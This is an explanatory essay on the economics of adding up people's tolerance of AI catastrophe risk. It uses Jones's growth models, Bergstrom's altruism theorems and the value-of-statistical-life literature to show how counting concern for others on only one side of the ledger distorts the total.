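# Counting altruism when adding up people's tolerance of AI catastrophe risk

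## Deciding what the total is meant to show

In the economics of artificial intelligence, risk tolerance means the highest probability of catastrophe that a person would accept in return for the benefits they expect from AI. A catastrophe here is AI killing all or most people. Economists have recently begun to estimate risk tolerance for individuals and for whole societies. The obvious way to estimate it for a society is to find out what each person in it would accept and add up the answers.

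People's fears are hard to add up because people care about each other. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe fears dying in it, but also fears for their children, for strangers, and perhaps for humanity itself. The children and strangers have their own fears, so adding up everyone's fears for everyone may count one child's life five or six times. Counting only what each person fears for themselves may leave out something people care about a great deal.

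These concerns can diverge in practice. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, messages about AI's risks to jobs and to children were the most mobilising and those about existential risk the least. Neither survey measured how much risk anyone would accept, but together they show that "fear of AI" covers several quantities, and the analyst has to decide which to add.

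### Risk in money

Economists usually measure concerns like these in money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a change, such as the removal of a risk. Willingness to accept is the least they would take in return for bearing a harm or risk. The two can be very far apart. A person who has $50,000 can pay at most $50,000 to escape certain death, but might refuse any sum to undergo it. Which measure suits AI depends on whether people have a right not to be exposed to the risk. If they do, developers owe them at least what they would accept. If developers are instead free to build, the relevant amount is what everyone else would pay them to stop.

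The value of a statistical life is the money people trade for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, although none of them has named a price for certain death. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million or more. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this approach to AI, multiplying a 1 percent risk of death by $10 million to get $100,000 per person.

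That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but the payment protects perhaps forty years of remaining life. A bigger worry is extrapolating from the 1-in-10,000 risk in the example above to a 1 percent risk, which is a hundred times larger, because people may not scale their price in proportion.

The $100,000 is a private value, meaning it counts only a change's effects on the person valuing it, so it covers their own death and nobody else's. The same arithmetic can be reversed to give a rough risk tolerance. Someone who expects $200,000 of benefit from AI and values risk at the $10 million rate should accept a catastrophe risk of up to 2 percent. The calculation does not specify where the $200,000 comes from.

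### From growth to an acceptable risk

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) derives a tolerance without guessing at a dollar benefit. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), compares two cases. Without AI, consumption per person grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows 10 percent a year, but adopting it carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies. AI is worth adopting as long as (1 − δ) times the welfare of a world with AI exceeds the welfare of a world without it. The tolerance is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal.

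The result then depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3, to an eighth.

Jones sets the scale using the value of a statistical life. A value of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average US consumption. With curvature 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a year of life at consumption c scores 7 − 1/c. A year at today's standard of living therefore scores 6, and the score rises toward a limit of 7 as consumption grows.

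The sum over the years ahead takes off 1 percent a year for impatience and 1 percent for the ordinary chance of dying. Without AI, the sum is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325, where the 0.04 also includes the 2 percent growth rate. With AI, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. Solving (1 − δ) × 341.7 = 325 gives a tolerance of 4.9 percent.

If AI also halves ordinary mortality, the score with AI rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, about 458, and the tolerance jumps to 29 percent. Extra years do not run into the ceiling that extra consumption does. As Jones puts it, they are in the same units as the risk. These are the working paper's cutoffs:

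| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Jones's July 2025 slides summarizing the published article give "2% or less" for curvatures of both 2 and 3, and 25 percent for a curvature of 3 with mortality halved. The growth assumption is also generous, because the earlier model starts the 10 percent growth immediately. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will delay the large gains and may bring the harms forward. Later benefits would lower the tolerances.

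Strictly, Jones's formula gives the tolerance of a planner who adds up everyone's utility. But everyone in the model is alike, so the size of the population multiplies both sides and cancels, and 4.9 percent is equally the tolerance of one self-interested person. The birth rate does not cancel, because the 1 percent that stands for impatience in the sum above is, in Jones's formula, impatience minus the birth rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives the same difference in a more general setting, where an individual discounts the future for their own mortality and for extinction risk, and a total for society subtracts the birth rate from that discount. If impatience is 1 percent and births are 1 percent a year, Jones's formula gives 3.5 percent instead of 4.9. A tolerance of 4.9 percent could therefore describe either a person who cares about nobody else or a more impatient planner who counts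 everyone yet to be born.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive and leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work. His simplest model starts from their remaining life expectancy, about 40 years, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise it to 1,400. Their expected lifespan then rises as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. The model doesn't discount later years or give additional years diminishing value. It is close to a pure case of adding private values, measured in life-years.

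### Three kinds of total

Real people differ in how much risk they tolerate. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so in Jones's model they accept more risk than richer people do. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones also suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

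These differing tolerances cannot be added directly, because everyone faces the same catastrophe. If one person would accept a 1 percent risk, another 4 percent and a third 30 percent, they do not together accept 35 percent. The analyst has to convert the percentages into money, utility or votes, which can be added.

The choice can determine the conclusion. For example, a nurse, a teacher and an investor in an AI company might each face a 5 percent catastrophe risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the risk costs each of them $500,000. AI's benefits are worth $100,000 to the nurse, $400,000 to the teacher and $3 million to the investor.

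A compensation test checks whether costs could be shared so that someone gains and nobody loses, which economists also call a potential Pareto improvement. This case passes, because the investor could pay the nurse $400,000 and the teacher $100,000 and still come out $2 million ahead. The payments would have to be made before the gamble. The test's best-known weakness is that it requires only that such payments be possible. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that unlimited compensation would let a large gain in convenient entertainment offset the ruin of a community's basic health, and proposes floors below which no gain can compensate for a loss.

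A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for society by combining individuals' utilities. Somebody has to choose the weights, which makes the judgment about distribution explicit. Suppose a dollar does the rich investor a tenth as much good as it does the other two, and nobody is compensated. The investor's net gain of $2.5 million then counts as $250,000 against the others' combined loss of $500,000, and the project fails. Jones's planner uses a rule of this type. Growiec and Prettner (2026) also use one in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth and, separately, how much that planner would pay to avoid the risk.

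In a vote, each person compares the actual risk with their own tolerance. The nurse and the teacher vote no, the investor votes yes, and the project loses two to one. It would lose by the same margin if the investor stood to gain $3 billion. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows how hard it is to combine individual rankings into a collective one that meets demanding fairness conditions. A yes-or-no ballot on a single level of risk avoids that problem, though a ballot among several AI policies might not.

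Concern for others affects compensation tests, social welfare functions and votes differently. In a compensation test, I may offer to pay for your safety but withdraw the offer on learning what your safety costs you. A theorem by the economist Theodore Bergstrom gives conditions under which private values are the right ones to add. In a social welfare function, each person's utility may already include other people's welfare, so a well-loved person can end up with more weight than a lonely one. John Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from axioms about choice under risk, but it does not by itself determine what the weights should be. In a vote, concern for others can change how a person votes, but each ballot still counts once.

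### Kinds of concern

An engineer who dreads dying in a catastrophe but also hopes for an AI-designed cancer drug has one private value that counts against accepting the risk and one that counts in favor. Concern for others takes several forms, which affect the total differently.

Pure altruism is concern for another person's overall welfare that accepts that person's own trade-offs between safety, money and other goods. For example, a gravely ill man might accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure. His mother might refuse that gamble for herself but, for his sake, want him to have what he would choose.

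Safety-focused altruism is concern for another person's survival but not for the other things that person values. A father might want his daughter protected from AI catastrophe but ignore that AI would double her income and that she thinks the risk is worth taking.

Concern for humanity's future means wanting humanity to continue or flourish, apart from any concern for people now alive. A childless woman of ninety has this concern if she would give up part of her savings so that people still exist in 2300, even though she has few years of her own life left to lose.

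Most people's preferences mix self-interest, concern for others and moral views. A person's all-things-considered preference combines all three. A ballot records this preference, and a survey often does too, unless the question is worded to prevent that.

Double counting means giving one person's gain or loss extra weight by including it in the total both directly and through other people's concern for that person. An analyst can check for it by asking whether the total already includes the person cared about and whether it counts that person's gains as well as their losses.

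Suppose AI would bring each of two sisters $120,000 of benefits and a 1 percent risk of death, which each counts as a $100,000 loss. Private gains of $240,000 exceed private losses of $200,000, so the project passes. Each sister also values the other's gains and losses at 30 cents on the dollar. An analyst asks what each would pay to spare her sister the risk and adds the two answers of $30,000 to the losses. Losses are now $260,000, and the project fails. But the analyst has left out what each sister's benefits are worth to the other, which is $36,000. Including both amounts raises the gains to $312,000, and the project passes again. It should pass, because each sister is better off and glad for the other, and counting altruism only toward the losses would have rejected a project they both wanted.

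If the sisters' concern for each other covers only survival, no $36,000 offsets the $30,000. Each sister weighs $120,000 of benefits against $130,000 of harm and would turn the project down. If the total left out their concern, the project would pass even though neither wants it. The sisters would give the same survey answer in both cases, but from different motives.

For the woman of ninety, the answer to the first question is no. A total built from the living does not count the people of 2300, so her concern for them does not repeat anything already in it. Jones comes close to this point at the end of the working paper. The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each gives an individual a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones notes that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that accounting for this feeling could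 lower the acceptable risk.

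## Handling concern for other people's overall welfare

The standard example of double counting comes from *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004). Alice and Bob live together but keep separate budgets, and they could move to a larger apartment that costs an extra $250 a month. It has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 a month for their own extra room. They are also fond of each other, so each would pay $50 a month for the other to have theirs.

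If they add up everything they would pay, the benefits come to $300 and they should move. If they add up only their private values, the benefits come to $200 and they should stay.

Suppose they move and split the extra rent equally. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she loses $25, and so does Bob. Alice values Bob's gains and losses at half her own, so his loss makes her another $12.50 worse off, and her loss does the same to him. Each ends up $37.50 worse off, compared with $25 if they were strangers. The $300 total was wrong because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but left out her displeasure at his rent.

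For any extra rent p, an equal split changes each one's private welfare by 100 − p/2. Adding half of the other's change gives 1.5 × (100 − p/2), or 150 − 3p/4, which is zero at a rent of $200. That is the sum of the private values. (The appendix of the 2004 draft has 3p/2 where it should have 3p/4, which would put the break-even rent at $100. Bergstrom's discussion in the main text uses the correct $200.)

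Splitting the rent unevenly doesn't make the $250 apartment worthwhile for both Alice and Bob either. Alice comes out ahead only if she pays less than $50, and Bob comes out ahead only if she pays more than $200.

### Why the altruism cancels

The same thing happens in a group of any size if everyone cares equally about everyone else. Write v for a person's private welfare and U for their overall welfare, including what they feel for others. If each person values a dollar of anyone else's private welfare at a dollars, then

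U_i = v_i + a × (the sum of everyone else's v).

Now add up the changes in U across all n people. Each person's private change appears once in their own U, and a times in the U of each of the n − 1 others. So

sum of changes in U = (1 + a(n − 1)) × sum of changes in v.

For Alice and Bob, a is 0.5 and n is 2, which gives the 1.5 above. The multiplier is positive whenever people wish each other well, so it scales up the total without changing its sign. If the private total is negative, the changes in U also sum to a negative number, and somebody must be worse off however the group shares the costs.

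The sign of the total can change if an analyst applies the multiplier to one side only. If private gains total G and private losses total L, the correct total is (1 + a(n − 1)) × (G − L). If the analyst asks people about their fears for others but not their hopes, the total becomes G − (1 + a(n − 1)) × L. In a large population, the multiplier can be large even when people care very little about each stranger.

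Bergstrom reports a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest that gives some idea of the size of people's altruism. On average, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a particular hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States. Going from the state to the country multiplied the number of people by nearly forty but barely raised the amount, so a single value of a can't describe these answers. The amounts may also be inflated, since nobody had to pay. But even a rough factor of five matters a great deal if it is applied to only one side of the comparison.

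For the person whose $200,000 of expected benefit from AI gave a risk tolerance of 2 percent, multiplying only the risk by five to reflect concern for others cuts the tolerance to 0.4 percent. Multiplying only the benefits by five raises it to 10 percent, and multiplying both leaves it at 2 percent. An analyst who counts people's concern about risks to others must therefore also count their concern about the benefits others would lose if AI were stopped.

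Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, express the same cancellation with two weights. α is the weight on what others get from a project, and β is the weight on the money others have left after paying for it. In a population of N people, private benefits are multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)α and private costs by 1 + (N − 1)β. Under pure altruism, α and β are equal, so the two factors cancel. In the AI case, α applies to others' benefits and β to others' risks, and the tolerance is the private tolerance multiplied by the benefit factor divided by the risk factor.

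The cancellation also works when people disagree about AI. Suppose AI carries a 5 percent catastrophe risk, which a mother and her gravely ill son each count as a $500,000 loss. AI's benefits are worth $100,000 to her and $1.2 million to him, because it might cure him. She loses $400,000 privately and he gains $700,000, for a total private gain of $300,000. She values his gains and losses at 60 cents on the dollar, and he values hers at 20 cents.

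If an analyst adjusts the private total only for the mother's fear for her son ($300,000) and his fear for her ($100,000), the result is a loss of $100,000. But the mother also cares about the cure. Her son's net gain of $700,000 is worth $420,000 to her, which more than covers her private loss, so she would accept the risk without compensation. Her net loss matters to the son as much as losing $80,000 himself, which still leaves him far ahead. Counting altruism in full therefore removes the mother's objection to a project that the private total already favored.

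To see why altruism drops out, suppose everyone pays exactly what a project is privately worth to them. Nobody's private welfare changes, so a pure altruist has no reason to pay extra on anyone's behalf. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) shows that this holds for projects of any size, including those that change people's chances of survival, and under proportional or progressive income taxes.

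An altruist will offer more for a project if she thinks others will pay less than it is worth to them, because she is glad of their bargain. In one of Johansson and Kriström's numerical examples, a project is privately worth about $198 to an altruist and $394 to the person she cares about. If both must pay the same price, she will support the project at prices up to about $264. The extra $66 is sincere, but she offers it only if the other person pays well under $394. Adding her $264 to the other person's $394 therefore assumes that the other person both gets a bargain and pays the full $394.

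### What Bergstrom proved

Bergstrom's theorems require pure altruism. Bergstrom defines a pure altruist as someone whose overall utility depends on outcomes only through people's private utilities, rises with their own private utility, and never falls when someone else's rises. The theorems don't require everyone's concern to be equally strong, or to add up in dollars.

A project passes the private-value test if the sum of everyone's private values for it exceeds its cost. Bergstrom shows that any project that passes is a potential Pareto improvement, because everyone could pay a little less than their private value and the payments would still cover the cost. Everyone would then be privately better off, and because nobody resents anyone else's gain, everyone would be better off overall. The published version, Bergstrom (2006), concludes that private values are the right ones to use if concern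 for others respects their private preferences.

However, some projects fail the private-value test and are still potential Pareto improvements. The simplest cases are projects that work as gifts. Suppose Carla is rich, her nephew Dan is poor, and she values each dollar he gains at $1.50. A project that costs Carla $100 and is worth $80 to Dan fails the test by $20. But Carla gets $120 of satisfaction from Dan's gain, and Dan gets $80, so both are better off. Both would be even better off if Carla gave Dan the $100 directly.

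To set such cases aside, Bergstrom calls a starting point distributionally efficient if redistributing money alone could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off, once their altruism is counted. In other words, everyone who wants to make a gift has already made it.

Even when people have already given each other as much money as they want to, a project that fails the private-value test could still benefit everyone. Suppose Carla has reached that point with Dan, who has $10,000 and a local clinic that opens 10 hours a week. Measuring money in thousands of dollars, Dan's private utility is the square root of his money times the clinic's weekly hours, or √(10 × 10) = 10. Carla's overall utility is her own money plus twice Dan's private utility. Giving Dan another $1,000 would raise his utility by slightly less than half a point, which is worth slightly less than $1,000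 to Carla, so she keeps the money.

Doubling the clinic's hours would cost $9,000. Dan would pay at most $5,000, which would leave his utility unchanged at √(5 × 20) = 10. Carla never uses the clinic, so the project fails the private-value test by $4,000. Suppose Carla pays the whole $9,000 and gives Dan $10,000. His utility rises to √(20 × 20) = 20. Carla has lost $19,000, but Dan's extra 10 points are worth $20,000 to her, so both are better off. The longer hours make money more useful to Dan, so a gift that wasn't worthwhile to Carla before now is.

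AI could have a similar effect. If it made cures cheap, donors who see little point in giving now might give generously, because each dollar would buy more health. Adding up people's private values before those gifts are made would miss this effect. Johansson and Kriström associate this kind of link between public goods and the distribution of income with Flores's *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics* (2002), and leave it out of their own analysis.

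Bergstrom's other main result uses a marginal test for public goods. A good fails the test if the most each person would privately pay for a tiny increase in it, summed over everyone, is less than the cost of that increase. Bergstrom proves that, under certain conditions, no increase in a good that fails can be a potential Pareto improvement, however large the increase and however much people care about each other. Likewise, no decrease in a good that passes can be a potential Pareto improvement.

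One of the conditions is distributional efficiency. The others amount to convexity, which means roughly that people who prefer each of two outcomes to the present one also prefer a mixture of the two, and that each further unit of the public good costs at least as much as the one before.

The proof shows why these conditions matter. If a public good fails the marginal test, a small cut saves more than enough money to compensate everyone, so the cut can make everyone better off. Suppose an increase could also make everyone better off. Mixing the cut and the increase in the right proportions would then restore the original amount of the good, and convexity ensures that everyone would still prefer the mixture to where they started. But the mixture would change only who has how much money, and distributional efficiency rules out a redistribution that everyone prefers. So the increase could not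 have made everyone better off.

A test using only private values can be unnecessary for a whole project but necessary at the margin, as the clinic shows. Dan would pay about $1,000 per hour for the first small increase in hours, and each hour costs $900, so the clinic passes the marginal test. He values further hours less and less, so ten more hours together are worth only $5,000 to him, less than their $9,000 cost, and fail the private-value test. The marginal test correctly leaves open the possibility that some increase helps everyone, but it doesn't settle whether this ten-hour increase does.

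For AI policy, the marginal test suits small adjustments, such as a slightly longer delay that slightly lowers the risk. Deciding whether to accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe at all is a large change, more like doubling the clinic's hours. If the total of private values favors going ahead, Bergstrom's first result applies and altruism can't reverse the verdict. If the total is against going ahead, altruism could in principle reverse the verdict, but only through gifts or compensation left out of the private total. All of this assumes that the theorems' conditions hold for a risk that could kill everyone at once, which is far from obvious.

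### Concern that feeds back on itself

So far we have assumed that people care about each other's private welfare. If they care about overall welfare instead, Bob's happiness makes Alice happier, which may make Bob happier still, and so on. Bergstrom (1995) models this in *A Survey of Theories of the Family* by letting each person's happiness depend on their own consumption and on how happy the others were a moment earlier. If the effects shrink with each round, everyone's happiness settles at a fixed level.

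The two sisters from the AI example each had a private net gain of $20,000 and valued the other's gains at 30 cents on the dollar. If they respond to each other's overall happiness, each sister's gain is $20,000 + $6,000 + $1,800 + $540 and so on, which converges to about $28,600. The total would be $26,000 without this feedback, and the decision would be the same.

If each of n people puts weight a on every other person's overall happiness, the multiplier changes from 1 + a(n − 1) to 1/(1 − a(n − 1)). It is still positive and still applies equally to gains and losses, provided a(n − 1) is less than 1, meaning that each person puts less weight on all the others combined than on themselves. Otherwise, each round of shared happiness is at least as large as the one before, and the total never settles.

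For two people with different weights, the condition is that the product of the weights is less than 1. Bergstrom finds that when the product is above 1, the couple disagree because each wants the other to have the better part.

When people care about each other's overall welfare, each person's welfare depends on everyone else's. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when such a system can be solved to give each person a single well-defined ranking of who gets what. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, find that in most cases it can. They were responding in part to Bell and Keeney, who had recommended using only people's non-altruistic values to avoid double counting and endless regress. Solving the system resolves the regress, but double counting is still a danger because each person's ranking already includes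 every round of feedback. An analyst who takes a person's full altruistic valuation and then adds something for the happiness it brings to others counts some of that feedback twice.

Feedback makes one-sided totals even less reliable. A combined weight of 0.5 on everyone else gives a multiplier of 2, 0.8 gives 5, and 0.95 gives 20. These differences don't matter if the multiplier applies equally to risks and benefits, but if it applies only to the risks, raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the risk tolerance by three quarters. No survey is likely to measure the weight that precisely.

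### The dispute over leaving altruism out

Bergstrom first argued for adding only private values in a 1982 chapter on the value of life. He reasoned that, with pure altruism, the marginal conditions for an efficient outcome are the same as if everyone were selfish. Another economist, Michael Jones-Lee, called this result "rather arresting." Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, took the same side in a debate about contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. According to Bergstrom, several environmental economists who discussed the paper with Milgrom found it hard to accept that altruistic values should be ignored. Michael Hanemann later objected that a value someone holds for altruistic reasons is as legitimate as any other.

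Hanemann's point about motives seems right, but it doesn't change the calculation. Alice's $50 for Bob's lounge is a real value, but it drops out of the total because her equally real concern about Bob's rent offsets it. If everyone is equally concerned for others, an analyst who counts every altruistic benefit and cost will reach the same verdict as one who counts none. Johansson (1992), in *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis*, accordingly derives separate rules for different kinds of altruism. Hanemann's objection matters in practice when there is no offsetting concern, as when people care only about others' safety.

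The offsetting term can also be missing when people value something for its own sake. Many people would pay to preserve whooping cranes they never expect to see. If they would pay so that birdwatchers can enjoy the cranes, the total already includes the birdwatchers' enjoyment and their taxes. If they just want the cranes to exist, nobody else's private value includes that. McConnell raised this question in a 1997 paper, *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?* The logic of Alice and Bob suggests that altruism can undermine the part of existence value that is really concern for other users, but it gives no reason to leave out the rest.

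The case is harder when some people are loved more than others. Suppose Bob values Alice's gains and losses at 50 cents on the dollar, but Alice is indifferent to Bob. A project gives Alice $100 and costs Bob $120. Bob gets $50 of satisfaction from Alice's gain, so his overall loss is $70. The changes in their overall welfare add up to a gain of $30, although the private total is a loss of $20.

Beeson and colleagues treat a positive sum of this kind as proof that the winners could compensate the losers, but here Alice couldn't compensate Bob. Each dollar she pays him makes him only 50 cents better off, because he is sorry to see her lose it. She would have to pay him $140 to make up for his $70 loss, and she has gained only $100. The private-value test correctly shows that compensation is impossible. The sum of overall welfare instead gives Alice's interests more weight because Bob loves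 her. Whether they should count for more is a question about the weights in a social welfare function.

If leaving altruism out seems too crude, surveys could ask people about the whole package, including its costs to others. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann favor using surveys to evaluate realistic policy packages directly instead of trying to extract abstract values. Respondents would then at least see both the benefits and the costs. But adding up their answers in money can still go wrong, as one of Beeson and colleagues' simulations shows.

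In the simulation, Alice, Bob and Chioma earn £2,000, £3,000 and £5,000, and each values the others' gains and losses at 20 pence in the pound. A project gives them benefits worth £300, £200 and £100, and they share its cost in proportion to income. These private values add up to £600, which is the most the project could cost and still be a potential Pareto improvement. Each person then states the most they would pay, taking full account of what the others gain and pay. The answers are £200, £191 and £167, which add up to only £558.

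The shortfall comes from the tax shares. Alice would support the project up to a total cost of £1,000, but she pays a fifth of the bill, so her answer is £200. Chioma would support it only up to £333, but she pays half the bill, so her view gets more weight. For a different distribution of benefits, the same method gives £602, which is slightly too much. Beeson and colleagues propose asking people to value the project as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, which removes the effect of their own tax share. In this simulation, that method and private values both give £600, but private values don't require anyone to imagine being someone else.

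It also matters whether the analyst questions individuals or households. *Individual and Household Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Quiggin, 1998) shows that when members of a household care about each other, the household's willingness to pay is less than the sum of what its members would pay individually. Alice and Bob, asked separately, might each say they would pay $150 for the apartment, but as a household they should pay no more than $200. A survey about AI risk that asked both parents what they would pay to protect the family, and then added the answers, would likewise overstate the household's willingness to pay.

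The $10 million value of a statistical life avoids this issue because it comes largely from studies of the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Bergstrom notes that these studies separate private values from altruism, since workers are pricing risks to themselves. Anyone who adds a premium to the $10 million for concern about other people's deaths also needs to add a matching premium for concern about other people's benefits.

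### Detecting a one-sided total

A one-sided error can be hard to spot because each number in the total may be accurate on its own. The most direct check is to list every term that reflects one person's concern for another and see whether the total counts both the harms and the benefits to that other person. If a total includes parents' fear that AI will kill their adult children, it should also include their hopes that AI will make those children richer or cure them, valued at the same rate per dollar. If the parents care only about their children's survival, leaving out the benefits is not an error, but their concern is not pure altruism either.

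Another check is to change the size of the population. When everyone is alike, population size should cancel out, as it does in Jones's model, but it doesn't in a one-sided total. The table keeps the $200,000 benefit and the $10 million value of a statistical life, and assumes that each person values a dollar of anyone else's private welfare at a ten-thousandth of a cent.

| Population | Concern counted for risks only | Concern counted for benefits only | Concern counted for both |
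|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 million | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.18% | 22% | 2% |
| 340 million | 0.006% | over 100% | 2% |

With a population the size of the United States, the same people would either refuse a risk of 1 in 10,000 or accept certain death, depending on which half of their concern for others the analyst left out. If a published estimate of society's risk tolerance falls steadily as the analyst adds more identical people, they have probably counted concern for others only on the risk side. When part of the cost is fixed, this check requires holding the cost per person constant, because a safety program with a set budget really is a better deal when it protects more people.

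The last check is to try the method on a case with an obvious answer, such as the two sisters who both gained from AI and were glad for each other. If the total is negative, the method has left out people's hopes for each other.

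## Handling concern only for other people's survival

Suppose a father and his grown daughter each face a 5 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, which each counts as a $500,000 loss. AI's benefits are worth $450,000 to him and $800,000 to her, because AI would greatly raise her salary. He loses $50,000 privately and she gains $300,000, for a total private gain of $250,000.

A pure altruist in the father's position might support the project for his daughter's sake, as the gravely ill man's mother did. But suppose the father cares only whether his daughter lives. He then counts 60 percent of the $500,000 she loses from the risk and ignores her salary. That makes him $300,000 worse off, on top of his own $50,000 loss, and the total becomes a loss of $50,000.

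This negative total is correct, because the father would need $350,000 in compensation to accept the risk and his daughter has gained only $300,000. Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge cancelled out of the total because she also minded his paying for it. The father doesn't mind what his daughter pays or gives up, so nothing offsets his fear for her.

In *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, Jones-Lee (1991) proves the general result that a planner who adds up utilities should count people's willingness to pay for others' safety in full if, and only if, their altruism is concerned only with safety.

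The word "exclusively" matters, because the result can change if the father also cares about his daughter's money. Suppose he values each dollar she has at 20 cents. Her $800,000 salary is then worth $160,000 to him, which cuts his loss from $350,000 to $190,000. If she paid him $240,000, he would subtract $48,000 because she had less money, leaving him $2,000 ahead overall. She would still gain $60,000. The project therefore passes again, although he fears for her life as much as before.

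### The altruism multiplier

A version of Beeson and colleagues' formula covers all these cases if everyone is alike. Suppose a safety measure lowers each of n people's risk of death by a small amount r and costs each of them t dollars. Each values their own safety at m, the value of a statistical life. Let α now stand for the weight each person puts on anyone else's survival, and β for the weight they put on anyone else's money. Each person's gain is then

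m × r − t + (n − 1) × (α × m × r − β × t).

The measure is worthwhile if this is positive, which means that the cost per expected death prevented, t/r, must be less than

m × (1 + α(n − 1)) / (1 + β(n − 1)).

The fraction is the altruism multiplier, which is 1 under pure altruism. Under exclusively safety-focused altruism, β is zero, so the denominator is 1 and all the concern for others' survival counts. For a couple with an α of 0.5, a private value of $10 million becomes $15 million. If people care more about each other's money than each other's survival, the multiplier is below 1. With the same private value, a couple with an α of zero and a β of 0.5 should value safety at only $6.7 million, because each would rather the other had the money than the extra safety.

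In a large population, even a tiny β greatly reduces the multiplier. Suppose each of 340 million people values a dollar's worth of any other person's safety at a ten-thousandth of a cent. If they don't care about one another's money, the multiplier is 341, and a statistical life is worth $3.4 billion. If they care about one another's money half as much as about one another's safety, the multiplier falls to about 2. When n is large, the multiplier is close to α/β, so an analyst needs to know the ratio of the two kinds of concern much more than the strength of either.

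Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extends the analysis to mixed kinds of altruism. Long (2013), in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, restates it for people who care only about their own families. The right value of safety is then an average across the population. It equals the private value when concern for relatives' safety is in proportion to concern for their money, exceeds it when concern for safety is stronger, and falls below it when concern for money is stronger. The formula above behaves the same way. Long also derives a general version in which anyone can care about anyone, to any degree. Giving everyone the same weights in that version produces exactly the formula above.

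Paternalism does not always change the value of safety. Andersson and Lindberg (2009), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, describe a pure paternalist as someone who cares about other people's safety and wealth but disregards their preferences. They credit Jones-Lee with proving that Bergstrom's result holds in this case.

For example, suppose a mother values her own safety at $10 million per statistical life and her adult son values his at $5 million. A measure would cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and cost each of them $700. She gains $300 privately and he loses $200. Each also values a dollar of benefit to the other at 50 cents, but judges the other's safety by their own standard. She thinks he has gained $300, which is worth $150 to her. He thinks she has lost $200, which costs him $100. The private total is $100 and the full total is $150. Their concern scales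 up the total without changing its sign because they override each other's judgment to the same degree, in opposite directions.

If the mother were the only one who cared, there would be no such balance. At a cost of $780 each, the private total is a loss of $60, but the $110 of satisfaction she feels on her son's behalf would turn it into a gain of $50.

### How large the multiplier is

*Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* (2021), published in Social Indicators Research, concludes that conventional values of a statistical life are too low by a factor of two to three. By that estimate, the $10 million figure should be $20 million to $30 million. The multiplier is largest for policies that affect children's mortality.

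Long's 2013 paper is an earlier attempt to estimate the same multiplier and describes the method in detail. A survey of 496 American adults described a company with ten safety devices to give away, each of which would lower its user's chance of dying in the next ten years by 1 in 1,000. Respondents divided the devices between themselves and one other person, whose age and relationship to them varied by question. They also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away 4.34 devices and 2.77 tickets.

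Long converts each division into a weight. Someone who gives away two devices and keeps eight values the other person's survival at 2/8, or 0.25, of their own. The average divisions give an α of about 0.77 and a β of about 0.38, so concern for survival is about twice as strong. In a simulated community of 625 people, Long finds a ratio of 2.2 for a policy that protects everyone equally and 3.0 for one that protects only children under five.

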